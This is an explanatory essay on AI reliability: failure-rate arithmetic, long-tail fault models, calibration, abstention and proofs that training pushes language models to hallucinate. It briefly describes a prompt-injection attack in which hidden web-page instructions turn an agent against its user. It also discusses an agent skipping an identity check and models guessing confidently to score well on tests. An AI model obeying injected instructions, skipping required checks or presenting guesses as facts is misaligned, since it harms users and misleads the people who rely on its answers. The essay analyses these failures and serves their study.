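# Why deployed AI systems keep failing while they rapidly improve

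## What it means for a deployed AI system to be reliable

Reliability is how dependably an AI system does the job people use it for. Capability is how much the system can do at its best or on average. A system can be highly capable without being reliable. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, leading AI systems pass professional exams in law and medicine and match specialists on PhD-level science questions, yet they still fail at some basic tasks. Many kinds of failure became rarer during 2025, but no combination of known methods makes them rare enough for critical uses.

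A deployed system is one in real use, such as a chatbot helping a student, a program sorting medical scans, or a car driving itself on a public road. Nearly all such systems today are learned systems, and their faults are hard to find because of how developers make them.

### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Dario Amodei, a founder of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a food-delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a person programmed it to. Much early AI worked the same way. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that the "expert systems" of past decades reasoned by explicit rules that anyone could inspect. When such a system gave a wrong answer, an engineer could find the rule responsible and correct it.

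A learned system starts as a neural network, made of layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number, called its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The weights are arbitrary at first, so the output is useless. Developers feed in an example, and an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network gives good outputs for examples like those in its training data, and often for new ones too. A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, where nobody has labeled the statements true or false.

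The finished system contains no rules that an engineer could look up. Its code mostly describes how to multiply numbers together, and its behaviour is determined by the values of billions of those numbers. Amodei concedes that nobody can say precisely why such a system picks one word over another, or why it occasionally errs when it is usually right. Developers therefore find faults mainly by running the system and examining its output, and a fault that no test triggers stays unknown until a user encounters it.

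Researchers can read some of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal states, which are lists of numbers, into English. The tool helped Anthropic diagnose problems in one of its models before release, although its training does not explicitly reward faithful translations. A complete reading is much further off. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but it now puts more of its effort into work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision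 for Interpretability*).

### Capability, reliability and the counting of failures

Developers usually report capability as accuracy, the percentage of test tasks a model completes correctly. Reliability is harder to define. Engineers traditionally define it as the chance that a system will do its job without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. Those terms are easy to specify for a water pump.

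In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that AI agents do not yet meet the conditions for a formal definition of reliability. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps using tools. One that handles airline refunds, for instance, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules and then pays the money out. It is unclear what counts as a failure for such a system. Suppose the airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check, and the caller turns out to be the real customer. The outcome is fine, but the agent should not have skipped the check. Nor can anyone list in advance all the requests an agent will get, and the software around it keeps changing. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure behaviour that anyone can observe and leave the formal definition for later.

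Pan and colleagues would rather keep the engineers' definition and specify it for each system by stating what counts as failure and under what conditions, and by treating test results as valid only for the exact configuration tested. They also insist on examining the whole system and not just the model. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The machine gets the wrong repair even though no single part of the system seems to have failed.

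Both groups want formal definitions eventually and disagree mostly about when. For now, a looser definition is enough. Reliability is how dependably a system does what it can do, repeatedly and under changed conditions, with fair warning of failure and limited harm. In *New Paper*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan compare this with what people mean by a reliable coworker, someone who gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes with imperfect conditions, admits to being unsure and makes mostly fixable mistakes.

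A failure rate is the share of uses, steps or miles in which a system fails, and it means little until one says which. A chatbot that gives false answers to 2 questions in every 100 has a failure rate of 2% per question. Exposure is how much people use the system, again in uses, steps or miles; a delivery robot that covers 40 miles a day has an exposure of 40 miles a day. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of failures:

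expected failures = failure rate × exposure

This formula explains much of why failures stay visible while systems improve. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each user asked one question a day and one answer in a thousand were wrong, there would be more than a million wrong answers a day. If the failure rate then fell to a tenth of that while use grew tenfold, the number of failures would stay the same.

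The formula also shows that a count of AI incidents can't give a failure rate unless someone recorded how much people used the systems. Pan and colleagues studied 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 when self-driving test cars from four companies in California dropped out of autonomous mode. Ranking the companies by the number of these events gives a different order from ranking them by events per mile.

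### Wrong answers, admitted ignorance and unfamiliar cases

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different answers, all wrong.

Instead of guessing, an AI system can abstain, either by declining to answer or by replying "I don't know", as a chatbot could to the question about the dissertation. OpenAI's comparison of two of its own models on a test of short factual questions shows how much abstention matters.

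| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate, but it also gave almost three times as many false answers. Pan and colleagues would count a system as behaving reliably when it detects that its reasoning lacks support and abstains or passes the case to a person. That seems right, but a system that abstained on every question would never be wrong and would be useless, so abstention rates should be reported alongside accuracy.

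Calibration is agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a weather service forecasts a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the service is well calibrated. Poor calibration does damage when people base rules on the stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a team of programmers who use an agent to look for bugs in proposed code changes and automatically block any change it flags with more than 85% confidence. A month later, the team finds that warnings with 90% confidence were correct only 55% of the time and that dozens of good changes have been held up.

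Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions it meets in use, as when an image classifier trained on daylight photographs has to work at dusk. The long tail is the many situations that are each rare but together make up a significant share of use. For example, hardly anybody asks about any one obscure person's birthday, but a popular chatbot gets a great many such questions. A thousand kinds of odd request, each making up one use in 20,000, add up to 5% of all use. A long tail can cause failures even if the world never changes, because training supplies few examples of each rare case.

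### Two agents, both right 90% of the time

Imagine an office that can choose between two agents for filing its documents. The office handles 1,000 documents a month, of ten equally common kinds. Agent A files nine of the kinds correctly every time and always puts the tenth, handwritten forms, in the wrong folder. Agent B does equally well on every kind, failing on one document in ten at random. Most of its failures are wrong folders too, but one in twenty permanently deletes the document. (The example combines two that Rabanser and colleagues use.)

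Two agents each file 1,000 documents a month with 90% accuracy, so both fail 100 times. Agent A misfiles all the handwritten forms and nothing else. The office will soon notice this and can give those forms to a clerk. Agent B can fail on any document, so somebody has to check all 1,000 to catch its mistakes. A successful trial run of Agent B also proves little, because the chance that it files the same document correctly five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

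Because Agent B's errors are random, a majority vote can correct many of them. If the office ran Agent B three times on each document and used the majority answer, it would get at least 97% right, provided the errors were independent. Voting wouldn't help Agent A, which would make the same mistake all three times. But each extra run of Agent B on the live files is another chance for it to delete a document, which voting can't restore.

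The deletions matter more than the randomness. If a misfiled document takes one minute to fix and a deleted one takes ten hours to reconstruct, Agent A's failures take up 100 minutes of the office's time a month. Agent B's take up 95 minutes for the misfiled documents and 3,000 for the five deleted ones, about thirty times as much in total. Engineers usually measure risk this way, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Accuracy is only a crude measure of the probability and leaves out severity. Even risk is an average, so a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% can look tolerable. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues, who use twelve measures of reliability, keep safety out of their overall score.

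The two agents would be indistinguishable if both were always right. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

### Assisting a person and acting alone

Whether a 90% success rate is good enough depends on what happens to the output next. A tool that drafts emails for a person to read and send can be wrong fairly often and still save time, because the person can spot and fix the mistakes. When an agent sends the emails itself, every mistake reaches a recipient. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. They credit human review for the wide adoption of AI coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability.

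Rabanser and colleagues suggest that when a system acts alone and the stakes are high, unpredictable failures stop mattering only once accuracy reaches somewhere between 99.9% and 99.999%. For a system that takes 1,000 actions a day, that is the difference between one failure a day and one every hundred days. They present this range as a judgement. Aviation has a much stricter target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

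Repeatability is part of reliability, but for some uses it is a drawback. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be of little use. Tools that assist people can be less reliable than agents that act alone, but only if someone checks their output. When a programmer approves code without reading it, the tool that wrote it is in practice acting alone.

### Four explanations

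Deliberate attacks also make AI systems fail. For example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an agent reading the page acts against its user. Attacks involve an adversary who looks for weak points, so they are a separate subject from the failures in ordinary use discussed here.

There are four main views on why those failures persist and what will become of them. The optimistic view is that better models and wider use will eliminate most failures, since each one discovered gives developers something to fix. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models make false statements because their training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Others think the main problem is the gap between training data and the world, and expect learned systems to fail whenever conditions are new. Rabanser and colleagues hold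 that greater capability does not automatically bring reliability, so developers have to measure and build reliability separately.

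## The view that better models and wider use will remove most failures

Optimists who think unreliability is temporary expect developers to fix failures as users discover them. They also expect each more capable model to get more things right, including many that nobody specifically trained it on.

Company leaders put the view most boldly. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, told CNBC in February 2026 that "AI became super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* points out that this was false, though it allows that he may have meant that hallucinations had become much rarer. Huang had been more cautious in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*. Amodei made a milder claim in 2025. BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate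 less than humans* reports that he suspected models "probably hallucinate less than humans", though "in more surprising ways", and did not see hallucination as an obstacle to AI with human-level intelligence. Both men's companies profit from selling AI technology, so their arguments deserve more attention than their confidence.

Amodei gives the fuller argument in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He has held since 2017 that clever methods matter little compared with a few ingredients: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, and a goal that training can keep pursuing at any scale. He cites two early language models as part of his evidence. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow range of literary text, and getting better at that text did not help it much with other kinds. GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the internet and began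 to handle tasks it had not been trained on. For example, a model given a list of house sizes and prices could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough statistical regression.

Amodei sees the same thing happening with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. They hope that enough variety will produce general competence, as it did with text, so that they don't have to train models on every skill.

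Amodei thinks models will become reliable as they keep improving. He recalls that Anthropic's models went from about 15% to between 65% and 70% on OSWorld, a test of operating an ordinary desktop computer, in roughly fifteen months. He says businesses still hold back because "computer use has to pass a point of reliability". The higher scores show that models can do far more than before, but not how they fail on the remaining 30% to 35% of the test or whether they would pass the same tasks again.

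### Reliable by definition

Some optimists would go further and say that a sufficiently capable system is reliable by definition, because it can do its job in every condition it meets. Catching one's own mistakes is also an ability. In the online discussion *Reliability is way more important than people realized*, one contributor suggests that people outperform AI systems partly because human minds are better at detecting and correcting errors, and partly because employers design jobs so that mistakes do less damage. If error correction is a skill, training that makes models more skilled should improve it too.

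High enough accuracy forces a system to be consistent. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by running each task several times, computing (2p − 1)² from the share of runs that succeed, p, and averaging over all the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the average accuracy, a, is at least one half, the average consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². With 90% accuracy, consistency can be anywhere from 0.64 to 1. Agent B in the filing office, which failed at random, would score 0.64, while Agent A, which failed only on handwritten forms, would score 1. With 99% accuracy the lowest possible score is 0.96, and with 99.9% it is 0.996.

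This calculation requires the system's accuracy in actual use, but developers measure accuracy on a sample of tasks in controlled conditions. Defining "sufficiently capable" as "right almost every time in real use" would avoid this problem, but we could not then infer from the definition whether developers will reach that level, or how soon. The definition also leaves out how severe the remaining failures would be.

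Arvind Narayanan, who works with Rabanser, doubts that scale alone will remove most failures. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 debate in Asterisk with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he said he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing power could solve reliability without new ideas. His point doesn't rule out a solution from new ideas, or the optimists' other argument, that use shows developers what to fix.

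### From one failure to a fix for everyone

Imagine a company whose AI assistant books hotels. A single failure would lead to an improvement roughly as follows.

1. A British traveller asks for a room on 03/04, meaning 3 April, and the assistant books one for 4 March.
2. The traveller complains, and the company's software saves the conversation together with the complaint.
3. An engineer reads it, looks for similar complaints, and finds that the assistant reads dates the American way no matter who is writing. There is no faulty line of code to repair, so the diagnosis is a description of the cases that go wrong.
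4. Staff collect or write several hundred such requests with the right answers. They add most of them to the training data and keep the rest as a test.
5. The developers train the model further. If this goes well, the model also handles versions that nobody included, such as 3.4 or 3/iv.
6. The same weights produce everything else the assistant does, so changing them can break something that used to work. Engineers call a new fault caused by an update, or the return of an old one, a regression. To catch regressions, they rerun the tests from earlier failures.
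7. The company loads the new weights onto its servers, and every traveller gets the corrected assistant at once.

A human travel agent who mixed up the dates would learn from it, but agents in other offices would keep making the same mistake. AI systems have an advantage here because, as Patel says, copies of a model can share what each has learned.

More users speed up the loop. Suppose a fault affects one booking in a million. With 1,000 bookings a day, the company would wait almost three years on average to see it. With 10 million, it would see the fault about ten times a day, and the engineer would have several examples to compare. A larger and more varied public also makes stranger requests and brings in money for more training.

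But the loop stops working when nobody reports the failure. Many travellers who notice the wrong date will correct it without reporting it. Other failures go unreported because the user can't recognise them. Someone who asks a chatbot for the title of a dissertation usually doesn't know the title, so they won't complain about a convincing false answer. They may even give it a thumbs-up, and it could then end up in the training data as an example of a good answer.

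Even a user who knows what went wrong may have no way to teach the model to do better. Patel has spent years trying to get language models to pick the best clips from his transcripts. He rates their work at about seven out of ten and says he can't coach them as he would a new employee. Amodei answers that a model can often learn what it needs by reading, as coding agents do when they read a company's code, and that there is a good chance developers will get models to learn on the job within a year or two. He still has doubts about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. He already sees skills carry over to these from checkable tasks, but he grants that they might not carry over fully. The loop has the same weakness, because it depends on somebody being able to tell a good result from a bad one.

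### A stock of faults that runs out

Software engineers have studied this kind of improvement for decades, under the name of reliability growth. One of the most influential formulas is due to Goel and Okumoto, who published it in 1979. The expected number of faults found after an amount of use t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of faults in the program at the start and b is the rate at which each remaining fault comes to light. The derivation in lecture notes from Colorado State University (2020) rests on one key assumption, that people find faults at a rate proportional to the number still left. In symbols, dm/dt = b(a − m). The notes also assume that debugging adds no new faults. The failure rate is then abe^(−bt), which shrinks by the same percentage in every month of steady use.

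In a program with 100 faults and a b of 0.1 per month, users will have found 63 of the faults after 10 months, 90 after 23 months and 99 after 46 months. The failure rate falls to a tenth of its previous level every 23 months. If AI systems improved like this, the optimists would be right, and we would only need to work out how long to wait.

The formula also assumes that faults are independent and equally likely to be detected, as the University of Kashmir's *Software Reliability Engineering* explains. Real faults differ enormously in how often they show up. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (1996), dropped the assumption that faults are equally likely to be detected and still got an encouraging result.

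They reason that if somebody corrects a fault the first time it causes a failure, a fault with failure rate λ will remain after an amount of use t with probability e^(−λt). Its expected contribution to the failure rate is therefore λe^(−λt). This is tiny for a common fault, because someone has almost certainly fixed it already, and for a very rare one, because λ is tiny. The contribution is largest when λ = 1/t, where it equals 1/(et), with e ≈ 2.718. A program that started with N faults therefore can't have an expected failure rate above N/(et), however common or rare the faults are.

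After a million uses, a program with 1,000 faults would thus fail at most once in about 2,700 uses, and after ten million, at most once in about 27,000. Bishop and Bloomfield checked the bound against an experiment in which researchers had tested three programs containing 31 known faults on random inputs. Most of the gaps between failures were longer than the bound's worst case.

### A tail of faults that does not run out

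That result depends entirely on N, the number of faults. An engineer can estimate N for an ordinary program from its length. It is much less clear that a chatbot has such a number, because people can ask it anything and there may always be another odd request that it gets wrong.

So suppose that the list of faults has no end. Fault i causes a failure with probability p_i on each use, and developers fix it perfectly the first time it appears. It survives n uses with probability (1 − p_i)^n. The chance that it is still there and causes a failure on the next use is p_i(1 − p_i)^n. Adding up all the faults gives the expected failure rate after n uses:

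R(n) = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)^n

How fast the failure rate falls depends on how quickly the faults get rarer. Suppose p_i = c/i², so that the second fault is a quarter as common as the first and the third a ninth as common. Developers have probably seen and fixed the faults with p_i well above 1/n, while those with p_i well below 1/n probably remain. The dividing line is where c/i² = 1/n, at i = √(cn). The surviving faults are roughly those beyond that line, and their probabilities sum to about c/√(cn), or √(c/n). (Replacing the sum by an integral gives a more exact figure, 0.89√(c/n).) The failure rate therefore falls as one over the square root of the number of uses, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many uses.

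If c = 0.06, for example, the most common fault affects 6% of uses, the second most common affects 1.5%, and all faults together affect about 10%.

| Uses so far | Failure rate per use | One failure in | Faults fixed so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 46 uses | 4 |
| 10,000 | 0.22% | 460 uses | 43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.022% | 4,600 uses | 430 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0022% | 46,000 uses | 4,300 |

The first four fixes remove more than three quarters of the failures. Later, the company needs nearly 4,000 fixes to cut the failure rate from one in 4,600 uses to one in 46,000. Each fix follows a failure that a user experienced, so the total number of failures keeps growing while the rate falls.

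The square-root pattern depends on the exponent and on the list of faults being endless. A tenfold cut in the failure rate would take only about 32 times the use if p_i fell as 1/i³, but a thousand times the use if it fell as 1/i^1.5. If the list stopped at the thousandth fault, the square-root pattern would hold up to roughly 17 million uses, and after that the failure rate would drop quickly as the remaining faults ran out.

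### What IBM's customers ran into

Old data on ordinary software fit the long tail fairly well. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) followed a military-style command and control system through testing. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total running time grew by a factor of 11.7, but the average time to the next failure grew by a factor of only 3.65, close to the 3.4 that a square-root law would give. They had consistently seen the same diminishing returns in their own work.

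The best-known evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 analysis of faults in IBM's software. It used problems that customers reported between 1975 and 1980, according to Ladkin's *Taking Software Seriously* (2005). Littlewood and Strigini write that about a third of the faults were so rare that each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Ladkin instead writes that a third of the *reports* concerned faults that rare. In both versions, customers as a group kept encountering faults that hardly any single customer would have encountered alone.

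That was possible because IBM had so many customers. A fault that appears on one machine once in 5,000 years on average will appear about once a year across 5,000 machines. Wide use exposed such rare faults, but removing any one of them made almost no difference to anyone. A program with 10,000 such faults would fail about twice a year, and each repair would reduce that rate by a hundredth of a percent. Adams concluded that after some hundreds of months of use, a typical customer was better off waiting for a problem than installing most fixes in advance, since fixes could introduce errors.

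Only around 2% of the faults in Adams's data caused most of the failures, as the software researcher Hatton notes, so developers who find those few can make a system much better in a short time. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball compared Adams's figures with their own theory of how large programs improve. The more common faults fit p_i ∝ 1/i², which gives the square-root law. Among the rarer ones, the pattern changed to one in which the failure rate falls as 1/t. A tenfold cut in failures then takes ten times the use, which is still a large increase but much less than the hundredfold increase the square-root law requires.

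### Imperfect fixes and changing use

All these calculations assume that developers fix a fault perfectly as soon as it appears. If only one failure in a hundred leads to a fix, it takes a hundred times as many uses to reach the same failure rate. Under the square-root law, the failure rate after a given number of uses is then ten times as high as in the table. The increase is larger in Bishop and Bloomfield's worst case, where the bound is d times as high if a fault has to cause d failures before anyone corrects it.

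No amount of use helps with failures that users can't recognise. Suppose the hotel company has reached the last row of the table, with one reported failure in 46,000 uses, but one answer in 1,000 is wrong in a way that no traveller notices. The true failure rate would be more than forty times the recorded one, and only an independent check of the answers would reveal this.

Bishop and Bloomfield show that a fault introduced by a repair is eventually subject to much the same bound as the old one, so bad fixes are less of a problem in the long run than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried, because there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do in the meantime. They think the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the system for a long time without failure. The calculations also assume that removing one fault doesn't affect the others, which is doubtful for a neural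 network because further training changes weights that many behaviours share.

Finally, the probabilities p_i stay fixed only while people use the system in the same way. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience of software development that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and then another tester quickly finds important bugs. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) uses programs written by AI coding agents to show that changing the inputs changes how many faults appear. The way people use chatbots and agents changes constantly. As the systems become more capable, people try new tasks, and for those tasks the count of past uses starts again near zero. Bishop and Bloomfield expect the failure rate to peak temporarily whenever people start using a system in new ways, and the long-run bound to hold again once people have covered all the new uses,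 which is reassuring only if the new uses eventually run out.

### When one improvement removes many faults

Optimists have a good reply to the arithmetic of the long tail, which is that better models reduce many faults at once. If training on a few hundred hotel bookings teaches a model to work out where a traveller comes from, the model may also start getting currencies, sizes and temperatures right, which would fix some mistakes that nobody ever reported. In the formula, this lowers many of the p_i together. A new model that halved every p_i would immediately halve the failure rate. Under the square-root law, fixing faults one by one would take four times the use to achieve the same reduction.

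Amodei's argument about general competence matters more to the optimistic view than the feedback loop does, because the loop is slow to fix rare errors and can't fix errors that users don't see. General improvement could fix both kinds. But Amodei's evidence is about models gaining skills they did not have before. His example of GPT-2 continuing a list of house prices, with results he calls "not great," doesn't show whether the same training also removes rare, scattered errors in skills that models already have.

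### What the view predicts

If the optimists are right, failure rates on a fixed kind of task should keep falling with each generation of models, and rare failures should fall along with common ones. Falling hallucination rates and the growing length of the tasks that agents can complete both seem to support this view. A long plateau in failure rates would count against it. Such plateaus are common elsewhere in engineering. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, says that most data on reliability growth show a short period of frequent failures, then a long period with a low but constant failure rate.

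If this view is right, consistency and calibration should also improve as accuracy does, without special effort. So far the evidence is unfavourable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. An optimist can reply that high accuracy forces consistency only when it is close to 100%, and that the tested agents hadn't reached that level. The reply is fair, but it will no longer work if agents reach 99% accuracy on realistic tasks and remain poorly calibrated or occasionally destructive.

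If this view is right, fixes should also last. Amodei says of trained models that "once you learn all those skills, you have them". A company such as Waymo, which updates its driverless taxis while they are in service, can test this. If updates often break things that used to work, developers are partly replacing old faults with new ones.

The best test of this view would be to compare the errors that users report with those that independent checkers find in a random sample of the same system's answers. Both should fall if better models are removing faults in general. If only the reported errors decline, wide use has mainly removed the errors that people notice.

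## The view that false statements are built into how language models learn

Improvements on one question can carry over to many others, and optimists count on this. For example, a model that learns to recognise British dates may also start getting British shoe sizes right. But learning one stranger's birthday doesn't help a model with another's. If it has never read the date, it can only guess or say it doesn't know, and there is a mathematical argument that training pushes models towards guessing even if every sentence in the training data is true.

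The fullest version of the argument comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, a 2024 paper by two of them, Kalai and Vempala, which didn't cover users' questions or the possibility of declining to answer.

### Judging statements and producing them

A language model gives every possible text a probability, so anyone can turn it into a judge of statements. If the probability of a statement is above some cutoff, count it as valid, and otherwise count it as an error. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly as a judge must also produce many errors when it writes. Their proof uses these quantities:

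- V is the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
- p is the distribution from which the training texts come. It contains no errors, so p(E) = 0.
- p̂ is the trained model, which produces text x with probability p̂(x).
- err = p̂(E) is the chance that a text the model produces is false.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half the texts in the test come from p, and half are false texts picked from E with equal chances. The model counts x as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|.
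- δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where T is the set of texts the model counts as valid. It measures how far the model's output differs from the training distribution in the total share of such texts.

Theorem 1 then states that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

A false text that the model classifies as valid shows where the 2 comes from. The text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice its share of the test.

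Let B be the set of all texts below the cutoff, including the valid texts that the model wrongly counts as errors. Training texts are always valid, so the valid texts in B make up p(B)/2 of the test. The model produces texts from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid texts make up at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Everything else the model produces from B is false.

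Suppose the training data don't include a certain woman's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365. There are 364 false dates, so the cutoff is 1/364. Every date falls just below it and is classified as an error. This is correct for the false dates but wrong for the true one, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is 0. According to the theorem, the model's error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. Its actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

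The bound is useful only if false answers far outnumber valid ones and δ is small. Next-word training tends to keep δ small because it reduces the loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to its training texts. If the model produced the texts in T more often than they occur in the training distribution, scaling down all their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals how steeply the loss changes with that factor, so δ is zero when small changes to the factor can no longer reduce the loss. They call this a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities inside the model, not the confidence a chatbot expresses.

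### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 covers every kind of error, but some are much easier to recognise than others. A model can learn to spot a misspelled word it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. It has no such patterns to learn for birthdays, so its error rate there depends on how many birthdays it has never read.

Alan Turing found a way to estimate such a number. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next bird will belong to a species not yet recorded, even if the total number of species is unknown.

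Suppose fact i comes up with probability p_i in both training examples and users' questions. The chance that the next question asks for a fact missing from N training examples is then R(N), the same sum that gave the failure rate for an endless list of software faults. The expected number of facts that appear exactly once is Σ N p_i(1 − p_i)^(N−1). Dividing it by N gives R(N − 1), which is nearly equal to R(N), so developers can estimate the chance of an unseen fact by counting the facts that appear once and dividing by N. If p_i fell in proportion to 1/i², they would need a hundred times as much text to cut that chance to a tenth.

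Kalai and colleagues' Theorem 3 turns this into a bound on errors. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr, the singleton rate, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set, which for birthdays is 364. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms lower this bound noticeably when there are few examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 19% with a billion examples but only about 8% with a million.

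The errors in the theorem come from facts the model has never read, not from the singletons. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that memorises every birthday it reads, even once, and guesses a date uniformly at random for everyone else. Its error rate is about 364/365 of the singleton rate, so the bound is nearly exact in this idealised setting. A real network may also forget facts it has read only once, which would add to its errors.

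No algorithm could do better without abstaining more often. The proof is in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Because the training data contain no information about an unseen birthday, we can treat the true date as if it were drawn at random after training, so the model can't have learned it.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tenth of the training texts about birthdays give the date as unknown. The memorising program would then decline a tenth of the questions about birthdays it hadn't read, and invent dates for the rest. It would decline these questions as often as the texts give the date as unknown, but which ones it declined wouldn't depend on what it had read.

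Real models fit the general pattern. They seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because these facts appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues also cite an experimental study by Miao and Kearns (2026), which largely confirmed the relationship between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

Singletons don't explain every false statement, though. Publications usually appear in several places, such as a personal web page and other people's reference lists, yet language models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. They also give the example of older language models that chose each word based only on the previous two. Such a model can't determine whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", so if both are equally common it will be wrong at least half the time, however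 much text it is trained on. Better designs can remove errors of this kind, but a fact missing from the training data has to be supplied from another source.

### How abstaining gets round the theorem

A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never makes a false statement, so the theorem can't rule out a model without hallucinations. In the example of the woman's birthday, suppose that all the relevant training texts give a date but the model always abstains. The model then puts all its probability on a valid reply that never appears in the training distribution. This makes δ equal to 1, which pushes the lower bound on errors below zero.

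The bounds therefore apply to a model that has completed only its first stage of training and still imitates its training texts faithfully. Developers train it further before releasing it, and they can teach it to abstain. Kalai and colleagues expect a well-trained chatbot to be poorly calibrated in their sense, and they reject the idea that hallucination is an inherent defect of language models. "Built in" is too strong for a deployed system, because later stages of training can counteract the pressure to guess that the first stage creates.

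Kalai and colleagues blame the guessing that remains on how tests are scored. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so any guess that could be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. A guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, compared with 0 for "I don't know".

They examined ten influential tests of language models and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit is small. WildBench scores answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user but 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors. Developers use test scores to choose their data, designs and training methods, so the scoring can influence a model at every stage.

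This is a good explanation of why guessing is rewarded, but the incentive doesn't fully determine what developers do. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it abstained on about half the questions in OpenAI's own test and was slightly less accurate than o4-mini. Kalai and colleagues got the same ranking when they ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions, with o4-mini ahead by 20.6% to 16.0%. But when they instructed both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly every question and moved ahead by 21.8% to 20.2%, which shows that the original ranking had reflected willingness to guess more than knowledge.

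### When a guess is worth making

Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking off points for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and an error costs L points. If a model's chance of being right is c, the expected score from answering is

c − L(1 − c)

This is above zero when c(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

c > L/(1 + L)

With no penalty the threshold is 0, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. For example, a model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.2 points on average by giving it when the penalty is 1, but loses 0.6 points on average when the penalty is 3.

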